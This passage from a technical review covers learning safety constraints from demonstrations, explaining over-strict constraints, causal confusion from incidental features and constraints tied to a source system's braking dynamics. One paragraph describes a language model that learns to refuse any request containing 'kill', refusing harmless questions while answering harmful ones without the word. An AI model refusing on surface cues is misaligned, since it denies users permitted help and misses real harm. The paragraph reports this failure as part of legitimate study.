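Only agents using the new method's constraint reached expert-level performance. Agents using either baseline's constraint committed no violations but earned less reward than an agent trained with no constraint, which itself earned little because the evaluation ended each episode at the first violation. Anwar and colleagues concluded that both baselines had forbidden too much. They reported these results as learning curves averaged over five runs, with no table of rewards, so the ranking is clearer than how much the rewards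 differed.

The GAIL baseline could do well on Ant because a network that rates only the expert's behavior as acceptable can still guide the same robot through the same task. Point and the damaged Ant needed to behave differently, and nothing in the network's training taught it to rate those other behaviors as acceptable, even though many were safe.

Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, repeated both transfers with ten runs each. The maximum-entropy formula above is exact only when each action's outcome is certain. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the method to uncertain outcomes using causal entropy, which bases each choice only on what the expert could know at the time. Baert and colleagues also made this approach work with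 neural networks.

In the repeat, their method did slightly better than Anwar and colleagues' method, and far better than the GAIL baseline and a variational method, which learns a probability distribution over constraints. The GAIL baseline again earned much less reward, but this time it also violated the constraint more often. The repeat therefore supports the ranking of the methods but not the explanation that the GAIL constraint was simply too strict. Both studies used an easy constraint, a straight boundary in the same place for every agent.

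### When the expert's range sets the limits

Some methods forbid unfamiliar places on purpose. In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) draw boxes around the expert's data and forbid whatever lies outside them. The boxes cover speed, acceleration and the readings of 16 sensors that detect nearby hazards. The method needs neither the reward nor a simulator to learn the constraint. Afterwards, they can prune any rule that a trained agent rarely breaks, reasoning that such a rule covers places that offer little reward.

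They tested transfer between two tasks, reaching a goal and pushing a box to a goal, both among hazards. For the Point robot, the average results over ten runs were:

| Constraint learned from | Task in which the agent used it | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Reaching | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Pushing | Reaching | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Pushing | Pushing | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Reaching | Pushing | 0.6 | 54.5 |

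Using the pushing constraint for the reaching task cut the cost by 84% but also cut the reward by 96%, so the constraint was too strict. Using the reaching constraint for pushing doubled the cost without increasing the reward, so that constraint was too lenient. The same procedure produced both constraints, and their strictness depended on how widely the source expert had moved. The pushing experts were poor, since agents barely learned to push the box even with the true constraint.

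Excess caution can also come from judging a whole trajectory at once. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* notes that some methods multiply the probabilities that the individual steps are allowed, so one unfamiliar step can make the steps around it look forbidden too. Even without such a step, a 500-step trajectory in which every step has a 99% chance of being allowed scores only 0.7%. The paper tested the variational method on a car that had to press buttons among hazards, using 40 human demonstrations. The resulting agent had a safety cost of 35, compared with 299 for an unconstrained agent, but its reward was −14.1, compared with 19.5. The human demonstrator earned 14.1 at zero cost, so the task could be done safely.

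### Leaving unvisited states unlabelled

A learner can instead treat the expert's absence from a place as missing information. This is a standard machine learning problem called positive-unlabelled learning, in which some examples are labelled positive and the rest are unlabelled. Peng and Billard (2024) apply it to constraints in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*. The expert's states are the positive examples, known to be safe, and the states an agent visits while seeking reward are unlabelled.

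They developed the method partly because of a flaw they saw in the network of Anwar and colleagues. Its two training updates conflict wherever the expert's and the agent's paths overlap. In a test with an obstacle made of two ellipses, that network classified some of the states in the demonstrations as forbidden.

Peng and Billard's method first runs the agent from the expert's starting points and keeps only the trajectories with a higher reward than the demonstration. Each of these probably breaks the constraint somewhere, but it is unclear where, so the method labels a state unsafe only if its distance from the nearest demonstrated states exceeds a threshold. It then trains a classifier on these unsafe states and the expert's safe ones, leaving out the rest. The agent retrains under the new constraint and the cycle repeats, keeping the unsafe states found so far.

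The threshold now determines how cautious the constraint is. If it is set to zero, the method forbids nearly every state that the agent visits but the expert did not, which brings back the original problem. For a simulated cheetah, Peng and Billard set the threshold by assuming that about 80% of the states an unconstrained agent visited were unsafe. Someone facing an unfamiliar hazard would have little basis for such an estimate.

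The results were safe but still cautious. When a robot arm had to avoid tall cylinders, the learned constraint covered 94.2% of the truly unsafe space, but only 47.6% of the space it forbade was unsafe. Violations occurred on 0.47% of steps. In another test, the method inferred a speed limit from 30 demonstrations, and the resulting policy broke the limit on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for the method of Anwar and colleagues. Peng and Billard also moved the start and goal positions in a task with four cups, and the arm still avoided the cups. Forbidding safe space around a cylinder does little harm when the goals are elsewhere, but it would stop the arm from picking up an object next to the cylinder.

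### Counting only better-paid behaviour as evidence

Counterfactual KKT, which Zhang and colleagues released in October 2026, counts behaviour as evidence of a hazard only if it would have earned more than the expert's, and doesn't use distance. The 2018 method of Chou and colleagues applies the same test but relies on known dynamics, while Counterfactual KKT works with learned ones.

The learner takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and makes 64 copies of the expert's actions with random changes. The learned model predicts where each altered sequence would lead from the same starting state. A sequence's score is its reward over the 24 steps plus an estimate of the reward still to come from its final state. That estimate matters because a robot could gain speed for a moment and then be badly placed for the rest of the task. The learner keeps only the altered sequences that score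 higher than the expert's own actions.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert is optimal and the model and the estimate of future reward are exact, every sequence the method keeps must break the constraint at some step. The proof is no reason to forbid the pantry in the earlier example, because a detour through it earns less reward.

A network then learns to give high constraint values to these sequences. Training also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. They require that the demonstrated states are allowed and that, wherever the expert could gain reward by slightly changing an action, the constraint prevents that change.

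The model and the estimate are only approximate, so Zhang and colleagues checked the selected sequences against the true constraints of five simulated robot tasks. In each task, at least 92% of the sequences contained a violation. But training raises the average value along the whole sequence, so it also raises the values of any safe states in the sequence. In a task with a hopping robot, about a quarter of the states were safe.

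In four mazes, the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learned from recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. In the five robot tasks, agents using the new constraints committed between 35% and 97% fewer violations than those using ICSDICE's. They earned more reward in two of the tasks and less in the other three.

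Zhang and colleagues also trained the network on each source of evidence alone. With only the higher-scoring sequences, it ranked safe and unsafe states well but placed the boundary so badly that it rejected every recorded transition in all five tasks. The simulated cheetah then had no violations and a return of −3, compared with 2,338 under the full method. With only the KKT conditions, the network was too permissive in four of the five tasks. The full method came closer but still admitted fewer transitions than the true constraint in every task, for example 24% instead of 45% for the hopping robot.

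All of these tests applied the constraint in the same task the demonstrations came from. In a new task, the network would also have to evaluate states that neither the expert nor any of the altered sequences had reached, and its training does not determine its output for those states.

The method also depends on knowing what the expert was trying to achieve. Suppose an expert drives a robot slowly to save its battery, but the reward model counts only the time taken. Faster driving then appears to earn more reward, so the learner infers that speed is dangerous, and the robot will drive slowly in every later task. If the model instead undervalues a dangerous shortcut, no sequence that uses it will outscore the expert, so the learner will find no evidence that the shortcut is dangerous.

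Zhang and colleagues tested a milder problem by replacing the true reward with a neural network trained to predict it. Violations rose to roughly two to six times their previous level in all five tasks. A network can predict the reward with only small errors and still get its slope badly wrong, and the KKT conditions use the slope. Training the network to match the slope too brought violations back to about their original level in two tasks, but in a third they remained more than four times as high. This fix requires the slope of the true reward, which nobody has when the reward is unknown.

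## Constraints inferred from incidental features

When an expert walks round something, a learner has to work out which of its features the expert was avoiding. Hazards often come with harmless features that predict the expert's behaviour just as well. A learner that relies on one of these instead of the actual cause suffers from causal confusion. The source task may never expose this mistake, because the hazard and the harmless feature always appear together there, but a target task that separates them will.

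### The light on the dashboard

The standard example is a thought experiment from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two neural networks learn to drive by behavioural cloning, which means predicting the expert's action from what the expert saw. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks predict the recorded actions well, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on. It drives worse than the second, despite having more information, because it won't brake for a pedestrian when the light is off, and the light comes on only after somebody has already braked.

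De Haan and colleagues reproduced this effect in two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the learner's input. Experts often repeat an action, so the previous action predicts the next one well. All the policies predicted unseen expert data almost perfectly, but when they acted, those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert's actions more accurately than the policy without it but played worse.

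They also point to an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, in the near-photorealistic world of the game GTA V. One policy saw the car's past positions and the other did not:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen expert data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

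The collision counts varied widely between runs, and the experiment did not isolate the cause. But the pattern is consistent with causal confusion, and the worse driver would have scored better in a test on held-out demonstrations.

An imitation method that practises in the environment can avoid the brake-light mistake. GAIL, mentioned above as a baseline for learning constraints, did about equally well with and without the extra input, although it needed far more practice. Many constraint-learning methods also let the agent practise in the source task, but this helps only if the agent's own actions can break the correlation. An agent that brakes at the wrong time soon learns that the light follows the brake, but some features occur together whatever the agent does.

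### A wet floor under a yellow mat

Suppose that in the source kitchen, a yellow mat covers every wet patch of floor and there are no mats anywhere else. The robot has a moisture sensor and a camera. Let $x_w$ be 1 if a patch is wet and 0 if it is dry, and let $x_m$ be 1 if a mat covers it and 0 otherwise. The robot learns a cost

$$\hat c=\alpha x_w+\beta x_m .$$

The true cost is 10 for a wet patch and 0 for a mat, so the correct weights are $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=0$. But in the source kitchen $x_w=x_m$ everywhere, so the learned cost is $(\alpha+\beta)x_w$. Even if the demonstrations fix $\alpha+\beta$ at 10, every split of that total between water and mat fits them equally well.

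In the target kitchen, some mats lie on dry floor and some wet patches have no mat. A dry mat now costs $\beta$ and an uncovered wet patch costs $\alpha$. If walking round either one loses 3 points, the robot behaves as follows:

| Points on wetness ($\alpha$) | Points on the mat ($\beta$) | Dry mat | Uncovered wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 7 | Less than 3 | Crosses it | Avoids it |
| Between 3 and 7 | Between 3 and 7 | Avoids it: spurious hazard | Avoids it |
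| Less than 3 | More than 7 | Avoids it: spurious hazard | Crosses it: missed danger |

The split between mat and water depends on details of training unrelated to safety. Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero gives each feature 5 points, so the robot is merely too cautious. If the camera's signal for yellow is three times as strong as the sensor's signal for water, the same procedure gives 9 points to the mat and 1 to the water. The robot then avoids dry mats but walks through puddles. A preference for few constraints doesn't resolve the ambiguity either, since "avoid mats" and "avoid wet floor" are one rule each.

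Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, give the general form of this argument for a robot that imitates actions. Put everything the robot observed into a matrix $X$, with one row per moment, and let $W^*$ be the weights that turn observations into the expert's actions. When features are perfectly correlated, there are nonzero weights $V$ for which $XV=0$, and so

$$X(W^*+V)=XW^* .$$

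The weights $W^*+V$ therefore fit the demonstrations as well as the true ones do. In the kitchen, $V$ is any multiple of $(1,-1)$, which moves points from the mat to the water. More demonstrations add rows to $X$, but $XV$ stays zero if the new rows contain the same correlation. In a target task without the correlation, $XV$ is no longer zero, and the robot's actions change.

Real correlations are often imperfect, so the data contain evidence that distinguishes the hazard from the incidental feature. If one mat in a hundred lies on dry floor, an expert who crosses it shows that mats themselves are harmless. But a rule against all mats is still correct for 99% of them, so it would lose little accuracy on an ordinary test.

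A language model trained to refuse dangerous requests can learn to respond to a word instead of the danger. If nearly all the training requests that contain "kill" are ones it should refuse, then refusing every request with that word fits the data almost as well as refusing harmful requests. The model may then treat a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer program as a hazard, and answer a harmful request that doesn't contain the word.

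### Measured failures in policies and rewards

*CUPID* (2025) describes an experiment in which a real robot made a mistake much like the one with the mat. The experiment also appears in Agia's doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). A robot arm had to take a book from a shelf. It should have used a horizontal pull if the book was free and a vertical pull if another book lay on top. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both motions, but the horizontal pulls occurred more often with a white background and the vertical ones with another colour.

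In the test, the background was always white, and the robot succeeded in 44% of 25 trials. It often pulled horizontally even though there was a book on top, which then fell. The stacked book was in plain view, but the robot acted on the background colour instead.

Learned rewards fail like this too, and they are closer to learned constraints because an agent optimises against them. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on pairs of trajectories, each with a label for the better one. They generated the labels from a known true reward, trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true one, and compared them. With 52,326 labelled pairs, the results were:

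| Simulated task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward moving the spoon in that direction, when it should have learned to reward a small distance between spoon and mouth. The two are equivalent only until the spoon reaches the mouth, and the agent continued past the mouth and behind the person's head. Under the learned reward, this agent scored 277 on average and the agent trained on the true reward scored only 124, so the fault lay in the learned reward, not in the agent's training.

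Tien and colleagues also varied the amount of data. Increasing it 67-fold, from 780 pairs to 52,326, raised success in the feeding task from 6% to 60%, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from zero to 1% in scratching. They made the trajectories in both sets by mixing random actions into an expert's behaviour. The larger set therefore probably contained more of the unusual situations that distinguish the right rule from the wrong one, which may explain why feeding improved.

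An agent can learn the wrong cue even from a correct reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right during training and agents learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. Similarly, an agent trained under a correct constraint could still learn to avoid yellow mats, and keep avoiding them in the new kitchen if its policy is transferred there rather than the constraint.

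### Few direct tests on constraints

None of the constraint-learning experiments described so far placed a harmless feature beside every hazard, then separated the two in a new task and counted the resulting errors. The argument for causal confusion in inferred constraints therefore depends on the algebra and on these related results.

Some of the earlier transfer tests were also unlikely to reveal constraints inferred from incidental features. Anwar and colleagues gave the Point robot a constraint that used only its coordinates, so no joint angle or speed could stand in for position. In the grids of Glazier and colleagues, the true constraints penalised colour, among other things, so colour was not an incidental feature.

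The closest work concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if a reward that relies on it stops working when the starting states or the dynamics change. It warns that pooling all demonstrations into one dataset, as is usual, can build such correlations into the reward. A soft constraint learned as a penalty is part of the reward, so the warning should apply to it too.

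Researchers could easily test this directly. They could learn a constraint in a gridworld where every hazard lies under a mat, then measure separately how often the constraint forbids mats with no hazard underneath and how often it allows uncovered hazards.

### Breaking the correlation

The most reliable remedy is to intervene by changing one feature while leaving the others alone. De Haan and colleagues built a method around this. If the learner observes $n$ features, the expert may have used any of $2^n$ subsets of them. They train one network that can act on any subset, by hiding random features at each training step. The learner then tries different subsets in the environment and keeps the one that earns the most reward. To avoid trying all $2^n$, it fits a linear model that estimates how much each feature helps or hurts. Another version asks the expert what to do in the states where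 different subsets lead to the most different actions.

In the two control tasks, the method found the correct features, and after tens of episodes of trying out policies, its reward was close to that of a learner without the misleading input. In the Atari games, the method first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 separate features. Trying out policies then worked well in two of the three games, but asking the expert questions did not help. The method also depends on features that are already separate. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the three inputs of one control task so that each was a mixture, the final reward fell from −137 to −145 when trying out policies and from −140 to −165 when asking the expert.

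Statistics on the recorded data can't replace the intervention. In the same control task, two inputs were causes of the expert's action and one was not. The false cause shared 0.65 bits of information with the action, more than one of the true causes did (0.38). A standard test is whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. All three inputs fell below 0.03 bits, so none counted as a cause by that test. The system was deterministic, so the previous state and action already determined the current state, and observing the current state added almost no information.

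For a safety constraint, trial runs have two further drawbacks. The robot has to walk on the wet floor to find out that it is dangerous, so the trials should take place in a simulator. Every mat in the source kitchen lies on a wet patch, so trials there would reveal nothing unless someone first put a mat on dry floor.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, find and hide misleading features by changing a task's starting state, which engineers can usually control. Their method doesn't require asking the expert anything. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides a feature the expert used. That is the right priority for safety, since hiding the moisture reading would be worse than keeping the mat. They demonstrated the method on two simple control systems.

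A misleading feature is much easier to deal with when it is known in advance. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that de Haan and colleagues had tested their method in simplified environments, with the misleading feature added by hand. The paper deals only with learners that copy the expert's previous action. Because the feature to suppress is known, the paper's own method can learn from recordings alone. An engineer who suspects that the mat is misleading the learner could suppress it in a similar way, but incidental features cause trouble mostly when nobody has thought of them.

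Recordings alone can also be enough if the disturbance behind the correlation fades with time. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, assume that each recorded action $a_t$ is the expert's intended action plus a random disturbance, such as wind, which also affects the states. Ordinary imitation would mistake part of the disturbance for the expert's intention. If disturbances $k$ steps apart are independent, then the history $h_{t-k}$, which ends $k$ steps earlier, carries no information about the current one. The correct policy $\pi_h$ therefore satisfies

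$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t-\pi_h(h_t)\mid h_{t-k}\big]=0 ,$$

because the disturbance averages to zero. The estimate gets less precise as $k$ grows, since old history says less about the present. A mat that stays on its wet patch throughout every demonstration is not a disturbance that fades, so this method would not separate the two.

Another approach prepares the agent for changes in whatever produces the correlation. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe a car that trains in heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Human activity links brightness to traffic, but the car doesn't observe that activity, and its policy may fail when an event fills the roads after dark. Ordinary robust training guards against any change in the dynamics up to a set limit. A limit large enough to include busy nights also includes so many impossible situations that the agent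 becomes too cautious. Ding and colleagues vary the hidden cause instead. They prove that for some problems with rewards of at most 1 per step, their approach earns at least $T/8$ more over $T$ steps in the worst case, whatever limit the ordinary method uses. They constructed those problems to show the difference, but their algorithm also beat the alternatives in eight driving and manipulation tasks.

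When the correlation is imperfect, removing some of the data can be enough. *CUPID* estimates how the robot's success rate would change if each demonstration counted for slightly more in training. It runs the trained robot and traces its successes and failures back to the demonstrations that most influenced its actions. In the bookshelf task, 25 runs were enough to single out the horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After the researchers dropped half of the demonstrations on this basis, success rose from 44% to 84%. A competing method, which looked for whatever distinguished failed runs from successful ones, attributed the failures to the stacked book.

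This could work only after the robot had dropped some books, an acceptable failure when the objects are books. The data also had to include vertical pulls in front of a white background. If a mat covered every wet patch in the demonstrations, no selection of them can distinguish the effect of the mat from that of the water.

### Having people mark what matters

People usually know why they avoided something, so they can show a robot the reason. In CIVIL, the teacher attaches small printed markers to the relevant objects and says things like "pick up the cup" while demonstrating. Software finds the objects that the teacher marked or mentioned and blacks out the rest of the image. The robot learns from these masked images. A second network then learns to extract the same features from complete images, so the robot no longer needs the markers.

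Dai and colleagues tried this on a real robot arm in four tasks with correlations they had built in deliberately. In the cooking task, a tomato can was always present when the robot had to stir vegetables, and a sauce bottle when it had to scoop meat. CIVIL succeeded more often than two alternatives in all four tasks. In three of them the test also moved the target to new places, so part of the advantage may come from locating objects better. The cooking task is the clearest evidence about causal confusion because the pan did not move.

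They also had ten people teach the arm to put a cup under a coffee machine, with five minutes for each method. The participants gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or about 9 with markers and speech. The researchers then trained a policy on seven minutes of pooled data from each method. The policy trained with markers and speech brought the cup to the machine in over 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for plain imitation, so the explanations improved success more than the extra demonstrations did. But the other objects on the table were placed at random, so the study had no built-in false cue, and eight of the ten participants had worked with robots before.

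Marking objects would not by itself solve the kitchen problem. A box drawn around the wet patch also contains the mat on top of it, so the mask would keep both. The teacher would have to name the property that matters, and the robot would need a separate measurement of it.

Even a correct list of relevant features may not be enough. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, performance improved greatly in the reaching task, but this did not help in the feeding task, where the model had misused a relevant feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. In the scratching task, the model did much better only when it received a ready-made signal that a proper scratch had occurred. Constraints often combine several quantities in a similar way, such as speed and distance from a person, and a learner given the right quantities can still combine them wrongly.

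### Testing for confusion before deployment

*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) looks for causal confusion in a trained policy before deployment. It picks out critical states, changes one feature at a time in each, and runs the policy from there. A failure alone is weak evidence of confusion, because the change may have made the task impossible. The method therefore also trains policies that ignore certain features, and reports confusion only if one of these does much better than the original policy in the altered situation.

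In a small traffic simulation, the policy had learned to follow the car in front and ignore the traffic light, which works as long as the other driver obeys the light. The method tested two critical states, with an average of 14 altered versions of each, and found the one where the car in front runs a red light and the policy follows it. In a taxi simulation, it flagged 4 of 16 critical states, all drop-offs where the policy relied on a description of the passenger instead of the destination. After Gajcin and Dusparic retrained both policies with the suggested features, the method found no more confusion.

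The researchers created the confusion themselves by scrambling the correct feature during training, so they knew what the method should find. They also chose three or four sets of features to compare in each simulation and inspected parts of the results by hand. Deleting a suspicious feature altogether can also be dangerous. In the traffic example, the movement of the car in front is a bad guide to the traffic light, but the agent needs it to avoid a collision.

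ReCCoVER's critical states are a poor fit for safety constraints. The method tests states that are more valuable to the agent than any it could move to next, such as the moment before a reward. A patch of floor that the robot has learned to avoid will rarely be one of them. The method also requires a score for each altered situation, and no such score exists when the true constraint is unknown.

An explicit constraint is simpler to check than a policy. An engineer can give the learned cost function a dry mat and then an uncovered puddle, and read off the two costs without running the robot. This takes minutes, but the engineer must already suspect the mat and know that a dry one is safe.

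## Constraints that depend on the dynamics of the source system

A constraint learned from only one vehicle can use the right features and still be wrong for another, because the learner may include the first vehicle's braking distance as part of the hazard.

### A car that cannot stop in time

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall. It is $x$ metres away and travelling at $v$ metres per second, and its brakes reduce its speed by at most $b$ metres per second every second. The failure set $\mathcal F$ contains the states in which the car has hit the wall ($x\le 0$). The car needs at least $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, so if it has less room than that, it will hit the wall however hard the driver brakes. These states and the failure set together form the backward reachable tube.

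At 20 metres per second, a light car with $b=8$ needs 25 metres to stop, and a heavy car with $b=4$ needs 50. If each is 30 metres from the wall, the light car can still stop in time but the heavy car can't. The cars have the same failure set, which excludes this state, but only the heavy car's tube includes it.

The general definition also allows for disturbances such as wind. Let $h(s)$ be the distance from a state to the failure set, negative inside it, and let $\delta$ be a rule that picks the disturbance at each moment. Then

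$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\delta}\,\min_{t\ge 0}\,h(s_t), \qquad \text{BRT}(\mathcal F)=\{s: V(s)<0\}.$$

$V(s)$ is the smallest margin from failure that the system reaches when the controller acts to maximize that margin and the disturbance acts to minimize it. For the car with no disturbance, it equals $x-v^2/2b$, the distance left after an emergency stop. With disturbances, the controller can no longer guarantee safety from a state in the tube, though the system may still avoid failure if the disturbance is milder than the worst case.

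### Why safe demonstrations fit both sets

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves that an expert who avoids the failure set and an expert who avoids the whole tube have the same optimal policies. A policy that never reaches the failure set can never enter the tube, because failure is unavoidable from there. A policy that avoids the tube also avoids the failure set, because the tube contains it. Both rules therefore permit the same policies, so the best ones are the same. The proof treats failure as certain inside the tube, which is true only if there is no disturbance or the disturbance is the worst possible. In an ordinary wind, an expert could enter the tube and still avoid failure.

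The same reasoning applies to any set between the two, such as the wall plus half the braking distance. The demonstrations can't determine which set is right, so the choice depends on the learning procedure.

The paper's main theorem shows that an idealised procedure chooses the tube. The learner starts with no constraint and finds the best policy for the reward. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the states that this policy visits from the states the expert visits. If $\rho_L(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ are the frequencies of those visits, the best classifier is

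$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)},$$

which is infinite wherever the learner goes and the expert never does. The theorem assumes that both of them maximise reward plus a bonus for entropy, so that they try every permitted action now and then. The unconstrained learner therefore reaches every state, and the expert reaches every state outside the tube. "Never visited by the expert" and "inside the tube" then mean the same thing, and one round of training is enough.

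The result also needs unlimited data and a classifier that can represent any function. With fewer demonstrations, the formula forbids every place the expert did not visit, as maximum-likelihood inference also tends to do. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) reports this error for a simulated robot that could stop instantly, so its tube was just the obstacle. The learned constraint marked the obstacle correctly, but it also marked the outlying parts of the area because the 150 demonstrations had stayed near the middle.

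### The experiment with two cars

To test the theorem without its ideal conditions, the researchers simulated two cars that had to drive round a circular obstacle of radius 1. Each car's state was its position and heading, and each had a basic forward speed of 0.6. The agile car could change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at up to 1.5 radians per unit of time. Both limits were 0.7 for the sluggish car. A disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

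These numbers make a large difference near the obstacle. The agile car can reverse at 0.9, fast enough to counteract the disturbance. The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so if it is facing the obstacle, it has to turn round before the disturbance pushes it in. A half turn takes it about 4.5 units of time, compared with 2.1 for the agile car.

The researchers trained experts that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations from them, with different starting points and goals. They learned a constraint for each car with the multi-task algorithm of Kim and colleagues and computed the true tubes separately with a numerical solver. The sluggish car had the larger tube. The learned constraints resembled the true tubes in plots.

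They also report accuracy, precision, recall and F1 scores in a bar chart, averaged over three random seeds. In the caption, they describe the scores as comparisons with the true failure set, but in the text they treat them as evidence that the constraint matches the tube. For the sluggish car, comparing the constraint with the failure set and with the tube should give different results. A constraint that matched the tube perfectly would have low precision against the obstacle alone, because much of the tube lies outside the obstacle. The plots are therefore better evidence for the theorem than the scores. The researchers attribute the classification errors to gaps in the demonstrations, which they limited because every task required training a new policy.

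Yang and Sibai offer some independent support. For a simulated pendulum, their learned constraint marked as unsafe both most of the failure set and the states that lead to it.

The effect is hard to see in an agile system, because its tube is almost the same as its failure set. The same is true of a grid without random moves, where the agent can always turn back. Anyone who tests a method only on such systems will conclude that the method recovers the failure set.

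### Moving the constraint to another system

If systems differ only in how strong their controls are, their tubes nest inside one another:

$$\mathcal F=\text{BRT}_{\text{fully agile}}\subset \text{BRT}_{\text{moderate}}\subset \text{BRT}_{\text{sluggish}}.$$

A fully agile system can stop or swerve at once, so its tube contains nothing but the failure set. For a target system that plans ahead, the two cars and the wall give these results at 20 metres per second:

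| Constraint learned from | Used by | Room the target keeps | Room it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car that stops at once | Heavy car | 50 m | 50 m |
| Heavy car | Light car | 50 m | 25 m |
| Light car | Heavy car | 50 m | 50 m |

The constraint learned from the car that stops instantly forbids only the wall. Under this constraint, the heavy car still brakes at 50 metres, because its planner can calculate that braking later would cause a collision. It behaves just as it would under a constraint learned from its own demonstrations.

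The heavy car's constraint makes the light car over-cautious. At 25 metres from the wall, the light car could safely travel at 20 metres per second, but the constraint limits it to about 14. This could force a detour if a route depends on passing close to an obstacle at speed.

A moderately agile source does not make a sluggish target over-cautious if the source's tube lies inside the target's. The paper argues that it also makes such a target over-cautious, because the target needs extra room to avoid the source's tube, which seems to count the braking distance twice. But from any state outside its own tube, the heavy car can stay outside that tube indefinitely, and therefore outside the light car's tube within it. Forbidding the light car's tube rules out nothing the heavy car could safely do. For example, if the heavy car starts braking 50 metres from the wall, it is doing 14 metres per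 second at 25 metres, and the light car would need only 12.5 metres to stop from that speed.

Double counting can occur when neither tube contains the other, for example when the source system brakes better than the target but turns worse. Real machines often differ in this way. The researchers argued all of these cases from the definitions and did not train a policy for one car under the other car's constraint.

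### Filters that check only the current state

The good result for agile sources depends on planning. Many robots also have a safety filter, which overrides the controller when it is about to do something dangerous. The definitions imply that a filter which checks only the current state would miss the danger, although the paper does not draw this conclusion.

The car that stops at once is the ideal source for a planner but the worst source for such a filter. Suppose the heavy car's filter uses the constraint from that car. At 30 metres and 20 metres per second, the heavy car can no longer avoid the wall, but the filter does nothing because the car is not touching it yet. If the filter also checks where the car will be a tenth of a second later, it starts braking at 2 metres, and the car hits the wall at 19.6 metres per second. With the light car's constraint, it starts braking at 25 metres,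 and the car hits the wall at 14 metres per second.

For the same reason, the tube is more useful to learn if the constraint will be used only on the system it came from. A filter that acts when the car reaches the edge of the car's own tube acts just in time. The researchers compare the tube to a value function, which makes good decisions easy to find but is harder to transfer than a reward.

The first version of the paper, from January 2025, predicted that a sluggish car trained under an agile car's constraint would probably enter unsafe regions while exploring. The final version drops this warning and concludes that the transfer works. Both could be right, because the warning is about a car that is still learning and the conclusion is about one that has found its best policy. During training, the car may have to crash to learn its braking distance, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

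Yang and Sibai built a filter that avoids the problem by taking into account how the state is changing. They used a learned constraint to label simulated trajectories as safe or unsafe, then trained a control barrier function on them, a function $B$ that is positive in states where the system can remain safe. The filter changes the controller's command as little as possible while limiting how fast $B$ may fall, so a car has to slow down before it reaches the boundary. The distance to the obstacle was already a valid choice of $B$ for the robot that could stop at once, but it would not be for a heavy car, because no available command would slow the car's approach enough near the wall.

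A simulated car had a collision rate of 1.8% with their filter and 0.3% with a filter trained on true safety labels. For a simulated quadrotor, the rates were 17.1% and 1.5%. They trained and tested each filter under the same dynamics, so these results measure performance only on the source system.

If engineers know the target's dynamics, they can treat the transferred constraint as a failure set and compute the target's tube around it. The result is exactly right if the tubes are nested and the source is no more sluggish than the target. However, this method takes a lot of computation. The solver in the two-car experiment divided each of three state variables into 200 steps, which gives 8 million cells. A quadrotor with six state variables would need 64 trillion cells at the same resolution.

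### Soft constraints and unreliable moves

A change in dynamics can also cause a missed danger under a soft constraint, even when braking distance is not involved. Yue and colleagues give an example in which entering a cell has a true cost of 1 and the threshold is 0.8, leaving out a discount factor common to all the figures. Because the expert avoids the cell, a learner can infer only that the cost exceeds 0.8, and it might estimate 0.85.

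In the target task, a move towards the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The learned cost of trying it is $0.9\times0.85=0.765$, which is within the threshold, so the agent makes the move. The true cost is 0.9, which exceeds the threshold. The estimate of 0.85 was good enough for the source task only because moves there never failed.

### A bound based on the angle between two transition laws

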